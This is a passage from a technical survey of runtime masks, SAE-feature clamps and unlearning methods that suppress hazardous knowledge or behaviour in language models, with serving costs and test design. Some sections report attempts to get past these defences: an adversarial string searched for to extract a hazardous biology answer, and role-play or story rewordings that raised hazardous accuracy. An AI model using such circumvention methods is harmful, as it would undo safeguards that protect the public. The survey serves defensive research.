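| RMU | 31.50 | 58.34 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.85 | 55.17 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.18 | 53.52 |

These scores cover all the biology questions, including those the model never knew, so they aren't comparable with DSG's. Both clamps lowered hazardous accuracy more than RMU did, but they also lowered general-knowledge accuracy by two to four points, while RMU didn't lower it at all. That fits the view that a single active feature is too weak a trigger, and that DSG does better because it requires features to be active in a certain share of the whole text.

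Refusal Clamp is also hard to interpret. A negative value should push the model away from refusing, yet the model's score on hazardous questions fell. In a small test, Khoriaty and colleagues searched for a string of characters that would make the model answer one hazardous question correctly. The string failed against both Refusal Clamp and RMU, and both models produced gibberish. The clamp may work by disrupting the model rather than by making it decline, which would be frustrating for a legitimate user who triggered it by accident.

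The RMU comparison has a flaw that favours the clamps. Khoriaty and colleagues used ordinary biology text when choosing features, but trained RMU with only Wikipedia articles as the text to keep. As they acknowledge, this may have led RMU to treat biology in general as dangerous.

### Using the features to change the weights

SAE features can also guide a lasting change to the model. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) selects features that are active much more often and more strongly on hazardous papers than on ordinary biology papers. It then trains small LoRA add-on matrices to lower those features' activations on hazardous text while keeping the hidden states on ordinary biology text unchanged and the model's writing coherent. After training, the model runs without the autoencoder.

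Ashuach and colleagues measured what the DSG biology test left out, accuracy on school and college biology.

| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, no treatment | 55.26 | 55.27 | 46.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 27.79 | 48.77 | 42.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 29.67 | 54.45 | 46.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no treatment | 68.29 | 76.81 | 61.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 34.54 | 67.75 | 59.50 |
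| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 30.93 | 74.13 | 60.28 |

RMU lowered Llama's score on ordinary biology by nine points but its overall MMLU score by less than two. A model can therefore get worse at a neighbouring subject while its general score barely changes, and DSG's test couldn't detect that kind of damage. CRISP lowered the ordinary biology score by less than three points, so SAE features can separate hazardous from ordinary biology reasonably well when the developer selects them for that purpose. But CRISP also reduced fluency on biological topics, from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2 in Llama. Ashuach and colleagues did not compare CRISP with DSG.

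SSPU (SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning), by Wang and colleagues, modifies RMU. It pushes the hidden states for hazardous text towards a random combination of feature directions unrelated to the topic, rather than towards any random vector. It also penalises weight changes outside the directions most related to the topic. Gemma-2-2B scored 23.91% on the cybersecurity questions after SSPU, compared with 27.13% after RMU. Both scores are close to chance, so the more useful difference is in school mathematics, where the model lost less than two points after SSPU and four after RMU.

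In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues subtracted a single cybersecurity feature's direction from the hidden state at a strength of 200, without a gate. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell to 29.94%, but MMLU also fell from 56.83% to 35.79%, and the scores for mathematics and truthfulness fell to zero. When they rewrote the hazardous questions as role play, stories or hypotheticals, this model's accuracy rose to between 33% and 42%, while SSPU's stayed at or below 25%. They take this as a weakness of SAE methods in general. It may not apply to DSG, which uses more features and a gate, but the gate adds the risk that the story around a question lowers ρ enough to switch the mask off.

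CRISP and SSPU suit a developer who will release the weights, since a recipient can leave out a runtime mask. On a hosted model, DSG's advantages are that it needs no training and that an operator can turn it off for approved users, such as a laboratory that works on vaccines.

### Evidence from larger models

Muhamed and colleagues tested DSG only on Gemma-2-2B and left larger models to future work. As of December 2026, no direct replication on a larger model appears to have been published, although suitable autoencoders exist. CRISP used one for Llama-3.1-8B, and *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) used others for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Both used them to guide changes to the weights. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a new weight-based method on WMDP with models of 8 and 34 billion weights, but compares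 it only with RMU.

The closest evidence comes from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), which tested a gated steering method, GUARD-IT, on models with up to eight billion weights. A small separate model converts each request into a vector and compares it with clusters of the material to withhold. If the request is similar enough to any cluster, GUARD-IT rotates the hidden state away from that material without changing the hidden state's length. Most tests used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors that the researchers first train a model to answer. In three Llama models, GUARD-IT reduced recall of the withheld authors and kept general performance within 0.01 of the original on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the gate, general performance in the smallest model fell to zero.

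This suggests that gated runtime interventions can work in a model with eight billion weights, but it is little evidence about DSG's features or ρ, because GUARD-IT uses neither. GUARD-IT also wasn't clearly better than retraining at that size. On the larger of the two sets of authors, three weight-based methods that still produced coherent text had better combined scores.

Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, examined how well SAE features isolate what a developer wants to withhold. They dampened features linked to individual TOFU authors and measured the ratio of damage on questions about those authors to damage on questions about others. In Llama 3.2 1B, the ratio rose from 3.1 with about 4,000 features to 6.1 with about 64,000. In the smallest GPT-2 model, it fell slightly, from 2.3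 to 2.0. If the trend continues in larger models, DSG could work better there with a larger autoencoder, but the largest model in this study is smaller than Gemma-2-2B.

*Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) found that ordinary SAE features were poor at isolating a single author. Using them damaged knowledge of other authors almost as much as knowledge of the target. The paper attributes this partly to how autoencoders are trained. An autoencoder is rewarded mostly for reconstructing the strongest patterns in the hidden state, and the pattern that distinguishes one author is weak. In one Qwen model, the three strongest background patterns had about 330 times the energy of the three strongest patterns left over for the withheld authors. Training an autoencoder to separate the target from the background made the features much more selective, and the resulting runtime method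 was competitive with RMU. Hazardous biology is a broader target than one author, so standard features may be adequate. To withhold one technique while leaving the rest of virology available, a developer might have to train a special autoencoder first.

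## What a runtime mask costs to serve

A runtime mask adds four kinds of overhead. The developer has to find the units once. After that, each request may take longer because the software has to evaluate the gate and multiply the activations, and the mask may also disable optimisations that make serving fast. The multiplication is usually the smallest overhead. Engines such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, process many users' requests together in a fixed sequence of operations, and a mask that differs between requests is hard to fit into that sequence.

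### The multiplication

Each feed-forward layer in Mistral-7B has three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers. Computing the layer's output for one token takes about 176 million multiplications (3 × 4,096 × 14,336). A mask on the layer's neurons adds 14,336 multiplications, an increase of less than 0.01%.

The mask also takes little memory. In Mistral-7B, a separate multiplier for every neuron in all 32 layers is 458,752 numbers, or about 0.9 MB at two bytes each. The model's KV cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so a full mask for one request uses about as much memory as the cache for seven tokens. If the mask changes only 1,000 neurons, the engine can store their positions and multipliers in a few kilobytes. If all users share one mask and only the gate's strength varies, the engine needs one copy of the mask and one number per request.

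Counting multiplications understates the overhead, because a GPU generating text token by token spends most of its time reading numbers from memory. The weights of one feed-forward layer take up 352 MB, and the GPU reads them once per step for the whole batch of requests. If the mask runs as a separate operation, the GPU must also read the activations and multipliers and write the results, which adds about 86 KB per request. This is negligible for one request, but the requests share the weights and may not share the mask. With B requests, the extra traffic is therefore B/4,096 of the weight traffic, or about 6% for 256 requests. If the engine applies the mask inside an operation that has already loaded the activations, it only needs to read the multipliers, and the extra traffic falls to about 2%.

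### What SGM's measurements show

Wang and colleagues timed SGM, the switchable mask for models that take images, on a single A800 GPU. They compared it with InferAligner, which adds steering vectors, and with ECSO. ECSO has the model check its own answer and, if the answer seems unsafe, write a new one from a text description of the image.

| Method | Latency | Relative to no treatment | Peak GPU memory |
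|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 2.32 s | 1.00 | 13.56 GB |
| InferAligner | 2.37 s | 1.02 | 14.05 GB |
| SGM | 2.44 s | 1.05 | 13.56 GB |
| ECSO | 3.23 s | 1.39 | 13.69 GB |

A 5% delay is hard for a user to notice, but the extra arithmetic accounts for very little of it. SGM scales the outputs of up to three matrices per layer, which takes at most 26,112 multiplications, or about 0.02% of the 135 million in the layer itself. Most of the delay probably comes from launching up to 96 small extra operations per token. The masked replies may also have been longer, but Wang and colleagues don't give reply lengths for this test. The memory figure is unchanged, as expected, because the multipliers take up less than 2 MB.

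A developer who doesn't need the switch could avoid the delay by folding SGM's multipliers into the weights.

### Finding the units, once or on every turn

Finding the units takes little computation if it happens only once. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method, AUSteer, takes about 15 minutes to score and select units and uses no more GPU memory than the model normally does. Integrated gradients takes more computation per example because it computes gradients several times, but a few hours of computation before release would matter little to most operators.

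The cost matters more when a system repeats this work during a conversation, and it is unclear how much of the work the dialogue bias system repeats. Nadeem and colleagues report that the gate takes 0.8 milliseconds per turn and the mask 0.5, on top of a forward pass of 28.1. These add up to 29.4 milliseconds, but the paper gives the total as about 28.5.

The paper labels its figures for the gate and the mask as per turn, but they appear to be per dialogue. The timing example has 113 dialogues with 565 turns in total, and dividing the gate's total time of 0.09 seconds by 113 gives the reported 0.8 milliseconds. The last column below divides every total by 565 to give the time per turn.

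| Step | Total time | Reported cost | Cost per turn, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 15.9 s | 28.1 ms per turn | 28.1 ms |
| Gate | 0.09 s | 0.8 ms per turn | 0.16 ms |
| Mask | 0.056 s | 0.5 ms per turn | 0.10 ms |
| Probing and scoring | About 75 s | 71 ms per probe | 133 ms |
| Attribution | 79.4 s | 703 ms per dialogue | 141 ms |

With these corrections, the gate and the mask add 0.26 milliseconds per turn, and the total is 28.4, close to the printed 28.5.

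The larger uncertainty is which steps run live. According to one passage in the appendix, the masks are computed before deployment, but according to another, attribution runs once per turn. Live attribution would add about 141 milliseconds per turn, five times as long as the forward pass. Some version of the probe has to run live because the memory score C depends on the conversation so far, but the reported overhead excludes probing. If attribution and probing both ran on every turn, the overhead would be about 274 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times that of the gate and mask alone.

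None of these figures measures how long a user waits for a reply. A reply takes a forward pass for every new token, and Nadeem and colleagues ran the tests in parallel on four GPUs.

LLM-CAS adds a delay that better engineering can't easily remove. Its controller needs a scored first answer before it can choose a correction, and attribution for each input takes further time. If an answer takes four seconds to write and one second to score, the user waits at least five seconds for the first word of the corrected answer, and the model generates twice as much text. For open-ended tasks, Zhang and colleagues mainly used a second language model with seven billion weights as the judge, which would take up about 14 GB at two bytes per weight.

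Zhang and colleagues describe the method as correcting errors in real time. That description is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, where a single forward pass gives the model's answer, but much less so for a chat service that displays each word as the model writes it.

### Running the gate

A gate can add almost no overhead if it uses numbers already on the GPU. Fereidouni and colleagues calculate that the live gate in GAPS needs a fixed number of simple operations per coordinate and no extra forward pass. It stores six vectors, each as long as the hidden state, or about 49 KB for a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates at two bytes each. The overhead is an estimate from the formula, not a measured time, but it is plausible because the operations are simple.

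Gates that run outside the GPU are slower. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that runs probes on a model's activations during generation. The library can stop a request but can't yet change activations, so its timings apply to the gate but not the mask. On a laptop processor running GPT-2, eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds each token took. A GPU generates tokens much faster, so the same delay would be a larger share of each step, about 13% if a step took 10 milliseconds. Khatri gives no GPU timings.

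Khatri also tested a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as a generation step. Throughput fell by 53% when generation waited for the probe. When generation didn't wait, speed was unaffected, but the probe processed only about half of the activations, so a gate that relied on it could miss tokens it should act on.

Waiting is worse on a shared server because vLLM computes each step for the whole batch at once, so a pause for one user's gate delays every user in the batch. A decision made outside the GPU can also arrive late. When one of Khatri's probes stops a request in vLLM, the model usually generates at least one more token first. A mask controlled the same way would probably start at least one token after the token that triggered it.

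### Fused operations and recorded graphs

Researchers usually implement masks with hooks, which are Python functions that run whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. Hooks are convenient for experiments but interfere with two common optimisations.

Kernel fusion combines several steps into a single GPU operation, so intermediate results don't have to go back to main memory. A mask between those steps can force the engine to split the operation. The other optimisation, CUDA graphs, records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it for every token, which avoids the delay of launching each operation from Python. Khatri points out that hooks don't run during the replay, so a mask installed as a hook could silently have no effect. To avoid this, the operator can turn the graphs off, which slows generation, or build the mask into the graph.

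In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use the second approach to read activations. Their tool, DMI-Lib, adds an operation to the graph that copies chosen activations into a separate buffer, and another process then moves them off the GPU. It added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time of offline batches and about 6% on average in moderate online use. Comparable tools had 2 to 15 times as much latency overhead. DMI-Lib only reads activations, but multiplying them in place should take less work than copying them off the GPU, so a well-built mask could plausibly have similar or lower overhead.

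Even reading an activation can slightly change a model's output. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B in vLLM, Yu and colleagues found that reading the hidden state or the feed-forward activations left the output bit-for-bit identical. Reading attention queries and keys at 16-bit precision changed it slightly, because the extra operation broke up a fused one. They couldn't read the attention scores without modifying the attention code, which never stores the scores in full. Feed-forward neurons are therefore relatively easy to reach in an optimised engine.

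Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that standard vLLM cannot change a model's internal states. Their IBM plug-in adds this ability, and since the version described in November 2026 it has built steering into vLLM's CUDA graphs by default. They describe the slowdown as small but don't give a figure. The plug-in changes the hidden state but has no component for masking neurons, so a developer would have to write one.

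A recorded graph can apply a changing mask if it always multiplies the activations by values read from the same place in memory. Before each step, the engine writes the current values there, using 1 wherever no mask applies, so the graph's operations stay the same.

A mask can also reduce the speedup from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in a single pass. The draft model imitates the unmasked model, so the masked model will probably reject more of its proposals. The final text still comes from the masked model.

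### Different masks in the same batch

An operator who masks only some requests needs to use different mask settings within one batch. Ko and colleagues' plug-in lets each request override the default steering method, strength, layers and vector. The same approach should work for masks, provided the engine applies each set of multipliers to the right request.

This matching is hard because vLLM combines all the tokens in a step into one table, with a row for each token. Suppose request A is processing three tokens of its prompt while B and C are each generating one token. Rows 1 to 3 belong to A, row 4 to B and row 5 to C. In the next step, A needs only one row, C may have finished, and a new request may have taken its place. The engine therefore has to match rows to requests again at every step. If it makes a mistake, one user's mask affects another user's reply.

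Khatri's library recalculates the assignment from vLLM's scheduling data and raises an error if it finds an unknown request. It also avoids passing the wrong vector to a gate trained on hidden states. To save time, vLLM's Llama-type layers postpone adding the feed-forward output to the hidden state, so a simple hook on a layer picks up only the feed-forward output. The error would be about as large as the vector itself, but the gate would still produce a score, so the operator might not notice.

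Large models often run on several GPUs, with each matrix split between them. Neuron masks suit this arrangement because each GPU needs only the multipliers for the neurons it holds. With four GPUs, that is 3,584 of the 14,336 neurons in a Mistral-7B layer. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applies steering vectors inside such a split model and notes that this requires no extra forward passes and lets the model reuse its KV cache. Reusing the cache saves time, but the cached entries still depend on the steering that was active when the model computed them.

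### What switching does to the KV cache

A mask changes the hidden state from which later layers compute their keys and values. In a model with 32 layers, masking neurons in layer 20 changes a token's cached entries in layers 21 to 32 and leaves those in layers 1 to 20 unchanged. Masking neurons only in the last feed-forward layer changes none of that token's cached entries.

Suppose a mask acts on layer 20, and the gate makes its decision after the model has read a 100-token prompt:

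1. The model reads the prompt with the mask off and caches the keys and values of all 100 tokens.
2. The gate identifies the prompt as a target and turns the mask on.
3. The mask now acts on each new token. But in layers 21 to 32, attention still uses the prompt's cached entries, which include the effects of the neurons that the mask silences.
4. After 50 tokens of the reply, the gate turns the mask off. The model computes the next token without the mask, but attention still draws on 50 entries computed with it.

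Turning the mask on or off therefore doesn't change the cached entries for earlier tokens. How much this matters depends on how much of the unwanted behaviour reaches the reply through attention to the prompt. If the masked neurons mainly affect the choice of next word, the old entries may do little harm, but if they detect a hazardous topic in the prompt and pass that information on, the mask could be much weaker than in a test where it was on from the start.

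When a gate runs only after the model has processed the whole prompt, the operator has two basic choices. Keeping the unmasked cache needs no extra computation but may weaken the mask. Processing the prompt again with the mask on gives the intended result but doubles the processing time for that prompt. The example gate, with a 5% false-alarm rate, fired on 5,090 of 100,000 requests. If those prompts were of typical length, recomputing them would add about 5% to total prompt processing, and each affected user would wait noticeably longer for the first word.

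The engine can recompute less if it stores some hidden states. If the mask acts only on the last 13 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers, the engine can save each token's hidden state just before those layers and restart from there. This takes 8 KB per token, a sixteenth of the KV cache's size, and reduces the repeated work to about 40% of a full recomputation.

An early gate can avoid recomputation. When the engine processes a prompt in one pass, all the tokens go through one layer before any of them enters the next. DSG, for example, reads and clamps its features at layer 3, so the engine could calculate the share of active tokens for the entire prompt at that point and clamp the features before layer 4 begins. However, engines such as vLLM often split long prompts into chunks, and the first chunk may have gone through every layer before the engine starts the second. The shortcut also doesn't help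 if the share first exceeds the threshold during the reply.

With a per-token gate, some cache entries are computed with the mask and others without it. If the engine runs short of memory, it may delete a request's cache and rebuild it later from the text. To reproduce the same entries, it has to apply the mask to the same tokens at the same strength, so it must save the gate's decisions as well as the text.

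### Shared prefixes

Many requests to a service begin with the same text, such as the operator's instructions to the model. Engines often compute the keys and values for this prefix once and reuse them across requests. This is safe for an unmodified model, but requests with different masks can produce different keys and values for the same tokens.

If the first user's request runs with the mask on and the second user's with it off, reusing the first user's cached prefix gives the second user a partly masked model. In the opposite order, the second user's mask doesn't cover the prefix. The engine therefore has to label each cached prefix with the mask and strength used to compute it, and reuse it only for requests with the same settings. LoRA adapters cause the same problem because they also change keys and values.

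In Mistral-7B, a 2,000-token prefix takes about 262 MB of memory, so separate copies for ten mask settings would take 2.6 GB. If the gate can output any strength between 0 and 1, two requests will rarely have exactly the same setting, so the engine can rarely reuse a masked prefix. Rounding the strength to a few levels limits the number of copies. The developer can also leave the mask off for the shared prefix and turn it on only for the user's text. All requests can then share one copy, but the developer has to test the mask with this setup, because it no longer acts on the operator's instructions.

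### Masks that save computation

Some masks are meant to make a model faster. Deja Vu (2023) uses small networks to predict which attention heads and neurons matter for the current input, and it skips the rest. TEAL (2024) sets small numbers in a matrix's input to zero so that the GPU doesn't have to read the weights they would multiply. Both are designed to leave the output almost unchanged by dropping units that contribute little, whereas a mask on behaviour suppresses units because of what they contribute to the output.

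Setting an activation to zero saves no time by itself. To compute the activation, the model has usually already multiplied the hidden state by W_gate and W_up, and those two multiplications are two thirds of the layer's work. Silencing half of the neurons by then could save at most half of the multiplication by W_down, or a sixth of the total. If the neurons to silence were known in advance, the engine could skip their share of all three matrices and save half of the total.

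The hardware also has to be able to skip the silenced neurons. GPUs read weights in blocks, so they benefit little when silenced neurons are scattered among active ones. In a batch, the engine can leave out a neuron's weights only if every request silences that neuron. If each of eight requests silences a random half of the neurons, only about 0.4% of neurons are silenced in all eight.

Dampening a neuron saves no computation because the engine still has to compute its full activation. Silencing neurons could save some, but most masks used to change behaviour silence too few to make much difference. Silencing 1,000 of Mistral-7B's 458,752 feed-forward neurons would save about 0.2% of the feed-forward computation, even if the engine could identify them in advance and the hardware could skip them all.

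## Testing whether a mask works and what else it changes

A mask can reduce an unwanted behaviour for reasons unrelated to the chosen units. For example, it may have damaged the model so badly that the model no longer writes coherent text. It is also possible that a one-line instruction would have worked just as well. To check for both problems, a developer compares the masked model with several alternatives and measures abilities that the mask should leave alone. Most of the recent evidence on side effects comes from steering vectors, so it is a better guide to which side effects a mask might have than to how large they will be.

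### Six conditions to compare

The developer should fix the units, the multipliers and the gate's threshold on separate data before testing. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, uses a calibration set to fix one strength for each method and keeps that strength in every later test.

| Step | Condition | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mask | – | The starting point for everything else |
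| 2 | Random units, equal in number and layer | No mask | The effect of disturbing the model at all |
| 3 | The chosen units, always masked | Random units | The effect of choosing these units |
| 4 | Gate forced on, ordinary inputs only | No mask, same inputs | The harm that a false alarm does |
| 5 | Full system | The chosen units, always masked | What the gate adds |
| 6 | A plain prompt or an output filter | Full system | Whether the mask is worth the trouble |

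The first condition is worth running twice, once without the masking code and once with it installed and every multiplier set to 1. The outputs should match apart from rounding. Lamsiyah and colleagues list such null edits among the controls for SAE features, where they matter most. If the software replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and a careless tester would attribute that loss to the mask.

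Using random units instead of selected ones had little effect on toxicity in the AurA experiments and removed nearly all of LLM-CAS's gain. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), silencing 50 selected neurons in Qwen3-4B reduced the score under study by 64%, while silencing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. The developer should try several random sets, because a single set might include a unit the model can't work without.

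The third and fifth conditions separate the effect of the units from the effect of the gate. On target inputs, the always-on mask should do at least as well as the full system, and any difference comes from inputs the gate missed. On ordinary inputs, the full system should do better. If the gate varies the mask's strength, the always-on mask should use the gate's average strength on target inputs. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of adapting the strength to each input with the effect of a different average strength, as it did in the dialogue bias study.

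Forcing the gate on reveals damage that is too rare to show up in a test of the full system. Suppose the mask lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by 10 points and the gate fires on 0.5% of them. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points, which a test with a thousand questions can't detect. Yet one in ten affected users loses a correct answer. The harm can be severe. *AlphaSteer* (2025) notes that adding a refusal vector to every input easily makes a model refuse harmless requests. The most informative inputs for this test are ordinary ones that trigger the gate without forcing, since they tend to resemble the target.

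The last condition is the easiest to run, and it often outperforms steering methods. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that selects SAE features and sets their activations. They had two Llama models answer 171 MMLU questions in 14 styles, such as humorous or concise, and compared Auto Steer with asking for the style in the prompt. Another model scored style from 0 to 5 and coherence on a five-point scale.

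| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no treatment | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no treatment | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer changed the style more than the prompt did, but it lowered accuracy by an amount few operators would accept. Part of the drop may come from formatting, because an answer without the required tag counted as wrong.

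### Trade-off curves

Sprejer and colleagues compared each method at one setting, which can make the worse of two methods look better. Suppose mask A removes half of the toxic replies and lowers accuracy by 2 points, while mask B removes 70% and lowers accuracy by 6 points. These results don't show which mask is better. A weaker version of B that removes half of the toxic replies might lower accuracy by only 1 point, which would make B better at that level, or by 4 points, which would make A better. Using the same multiplier for both masks doesn't make the comparison fair, because halving the activations of a thousand very active neurons changes a model more than halving those of a thousand less active ones.

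Running each method at many strengths and plotting the unwanted behaviour against the damage gives a fairer comparison. The curves show which method does less damage for the same effect. If they cross, the choice depends on how much damage the operator will accept. The choice can also depend on how the developer measures damage. When Fereidouni and colleagues plotted toxicity against perplexity, GAPS matched or beat the methods without its gates in both models. When they measured damage with MMLU instead, all the methods performed about equally well in Qwen over most of the range.

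In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues drew such curves for steering methods, prompts and fine-tuning on two Gemma-2 models. They tried to make replies express a given concept, and measured side effects by averaging eleven measures, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than a prompt written for the concept also had larger side effects. In the smaller model, a learned method called A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the prompt raised it by 0.96. But A-PSR also reduced the replies' relevance to the question by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the prompt.

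A-PSR had beaten the prompt on a narrower score that combined the concept with relevance and fluency, so its apparent advantage depended on which side effects the score included. The study has limited bearing on masks because it tested adding a concept, while masks usually suppress one. A hostile user may also find it easier to talk a model out of following a prompt than to get around a mask, so a fair comparison needs to include some hostile users.

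### How many cases a test needs

If a gate's false-alarm rate is p, the probability that n independent ordinary inputs all pass without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 5% when p is 0.001:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 ordinary inputs must therefore pass with no false alarm. A test that allows one false alarm needs about 4,700 inputs, and a test that allows two needs about 6,300.

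A good gate can easily fail the smallest version of this test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, 3,000 inputs will produce at least one false alarm 78% of the time. A larger test that allows a few false alarms is therefore better. The developer has to choose the number of inputs in advance, and needs a new set of inputs if they raise the threshold after seeing a false alarm.

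The inputs also have to resemble real traffic. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 questions are much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate questions, and finding no problems in English is little evidence that there are none in Korean. Misses need a separate test, where about 300 varied target inputs without a miss would support a miss rate below 1%.

Rewording the inputs is an important test for misses. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then trained a classifier to tell their hidden states apart. Across five models, the classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.9997. In four of the models, they also worked almost perfectly on questions from other subjects. But when Zolfaghari reworded the original questions, the AUROC fell to between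 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance. A gate built on such a classifier could pass a test on new subjects and still fail on reworded questions.

In the same study, Zolfaghari added the direction that separated the two copies to the honest copy's hidden state at several strengths, some negative, and used 60 questions per condition. With a rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 0.065. If the two samples are independent, two conditions have to differ by about 18 percentage points before the difference is clearly more than noise. In six of the seven runs, the largest positive and negative strengths gave error rates only 2 to 5 points apart, a gap that noise alone could produce.

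Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, but its results were harder to interpret.

| Steering strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |

Errors rose sharply at both −1 and 1, although pushing in opposite directions should have had opposite effects if the direction controlled honesty. Steering probably caused the errors by making the text incoherent. Most of the steered Llama outputs that Zolfaghari inspected were repeated fragments. The scoring program compared each output with a correct and an incorrect reference answer, so it assigned even gibberish to one or the other. Zolfaghari drew no causal conclusion from the experiment.

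Counting broken replies as a separate category would have exposed this problem immediately, and using more cases would have reduced the noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 45%, a test needs about 1,560 cases per condition, though asking the same questions in both conditions usually lowers that number. Testing many measures also makes false results more likely. If a harmless mask goes through 15 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of falsely showing a change, the chance of at least one false result is 54%. The developer should therefore name the most important measures beforehand and retest any surprising result on new data.

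### Averages that hide what changed

Even a large test can mislead if its average combines improvements with failures. Research on language neurons is an example. Studies from 2024 found that setting the activations of certain neurons could switch the language a model writes in. They mostly used models without instruction tuning and prompts that didn't name a language.

Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, repeated the test under more realistic conditions, using four instruction-tuned models and telling each one which language to use. For each language, they ranked neurons by how well each neuron's average activation identified text in that language. They then clamped each of the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 neurons to its median value on such text.

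Xie and colleagues report that output in the wrong language fell by 0.83% and task performance improved by 0.1% on average, but individual results varied greatly.

| Model and task | Wrong language before | Wrong language after |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, Japanese questions | 72% | 25% |
| BLOOMZ, Japanese summaries | 85% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B, Chinese questions | 14% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Chinese summaries | 18% | 31% |
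| BLOOMZ, Indonesian summaries | 13% | 34% |

Of the 48 combinations of model, language and task, 29 improved, 13 got worse and 6 stayed the same. The average reduction was about 2.5 percentage points, more than the paper's headline figure, but two results for BLOOMZ in Japanese account for 70% of the total. The other 46 average only 0.8 points. An operator would therefore learn little from either average and would have to test the particular model and language they use.

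Even the net result for one model and one language can hide changes in both directions. On Japanese questions, the intervention switched 20% of the smaller Llama 2 model's answers to the right language and 16% to a wrong one. It also changed the meaning of many answers, which helps explain why performance hardly improved. In most of the failures that Xie and colleagues analysed, the intervention raised the probability of words in the right language, but not enough to make one of them the most likely. The models always chose the most likely word, so the text stayed in the wrong language. The same intervention might have had a more visible effect with random sampling, so a test should use the same sampling settings as the deployed system.

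Aggregate bias scores can hide what an intervention changes. According to *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The aggregate scores did not distinguish these two effects, but separate counts of stereotyped, unstereotyped and irrelevant answers would.

### Knowledge, fluency and long conversations

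*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides side effects into three levels. The first is general ability, such as fluency, knowledge and mathematics. The second is behaviour closely related to the target, and the third is whether that related behaviour persists under unusual or hostile inputs. Most earlier studies of steering tested only the first level, if any.

General ability can remain largely intact when the developer limits the strength of the steering. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested five steering methods in *SteeringSafety* and discarded any setting that changed next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. On average, reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percentage points, far less than the losses with Auto Steer. The methods and tasks also differed, so the limit may explain only part of the gap.

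Siu and colleagues also found little change on questions about long documents. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens in a long conversation when a gate switches the mask on and off. A developer can test this by running the same scripted conversation with the mask off, with it on throughout, and with it on for a few turns in the middle, then asking questions near the end about facts from the beginning. The third version matters most because its later replies use a KV cache that the model computed partly with the mask on.

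Agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, need a separate test. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that a steering strength calibrated in single-turn chat did not carry over to an agent, so an intervention that is safe in one setting can be much too strong or too weak in the other.

### Other languages and neighbouring topics

An intervention can keep its intended effect in another language while its side effects grow. Yang and colleagues used English data to build their interventions for the smaller Gemma model, then tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For 11 of the 13 methods, replies lost more relevance than in English. The simplest steering method raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and on average in the other four languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61, and the loss of fluency from 0.26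 to 0.58.

Masks that target one language's neurons need particular care because they may also affect other languages. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that amplifying one language's neurons sometimes improved results in that language but generally worsened them in others.

The ordinary inputs should include many legitimate questions close to the target topic, which DSG's biology test left out. For a mask on hazardous biology, these could be university biology questions and requests from vaccine researchers. For a mask on social bias, they could be factual questions about pay gaps or migration.

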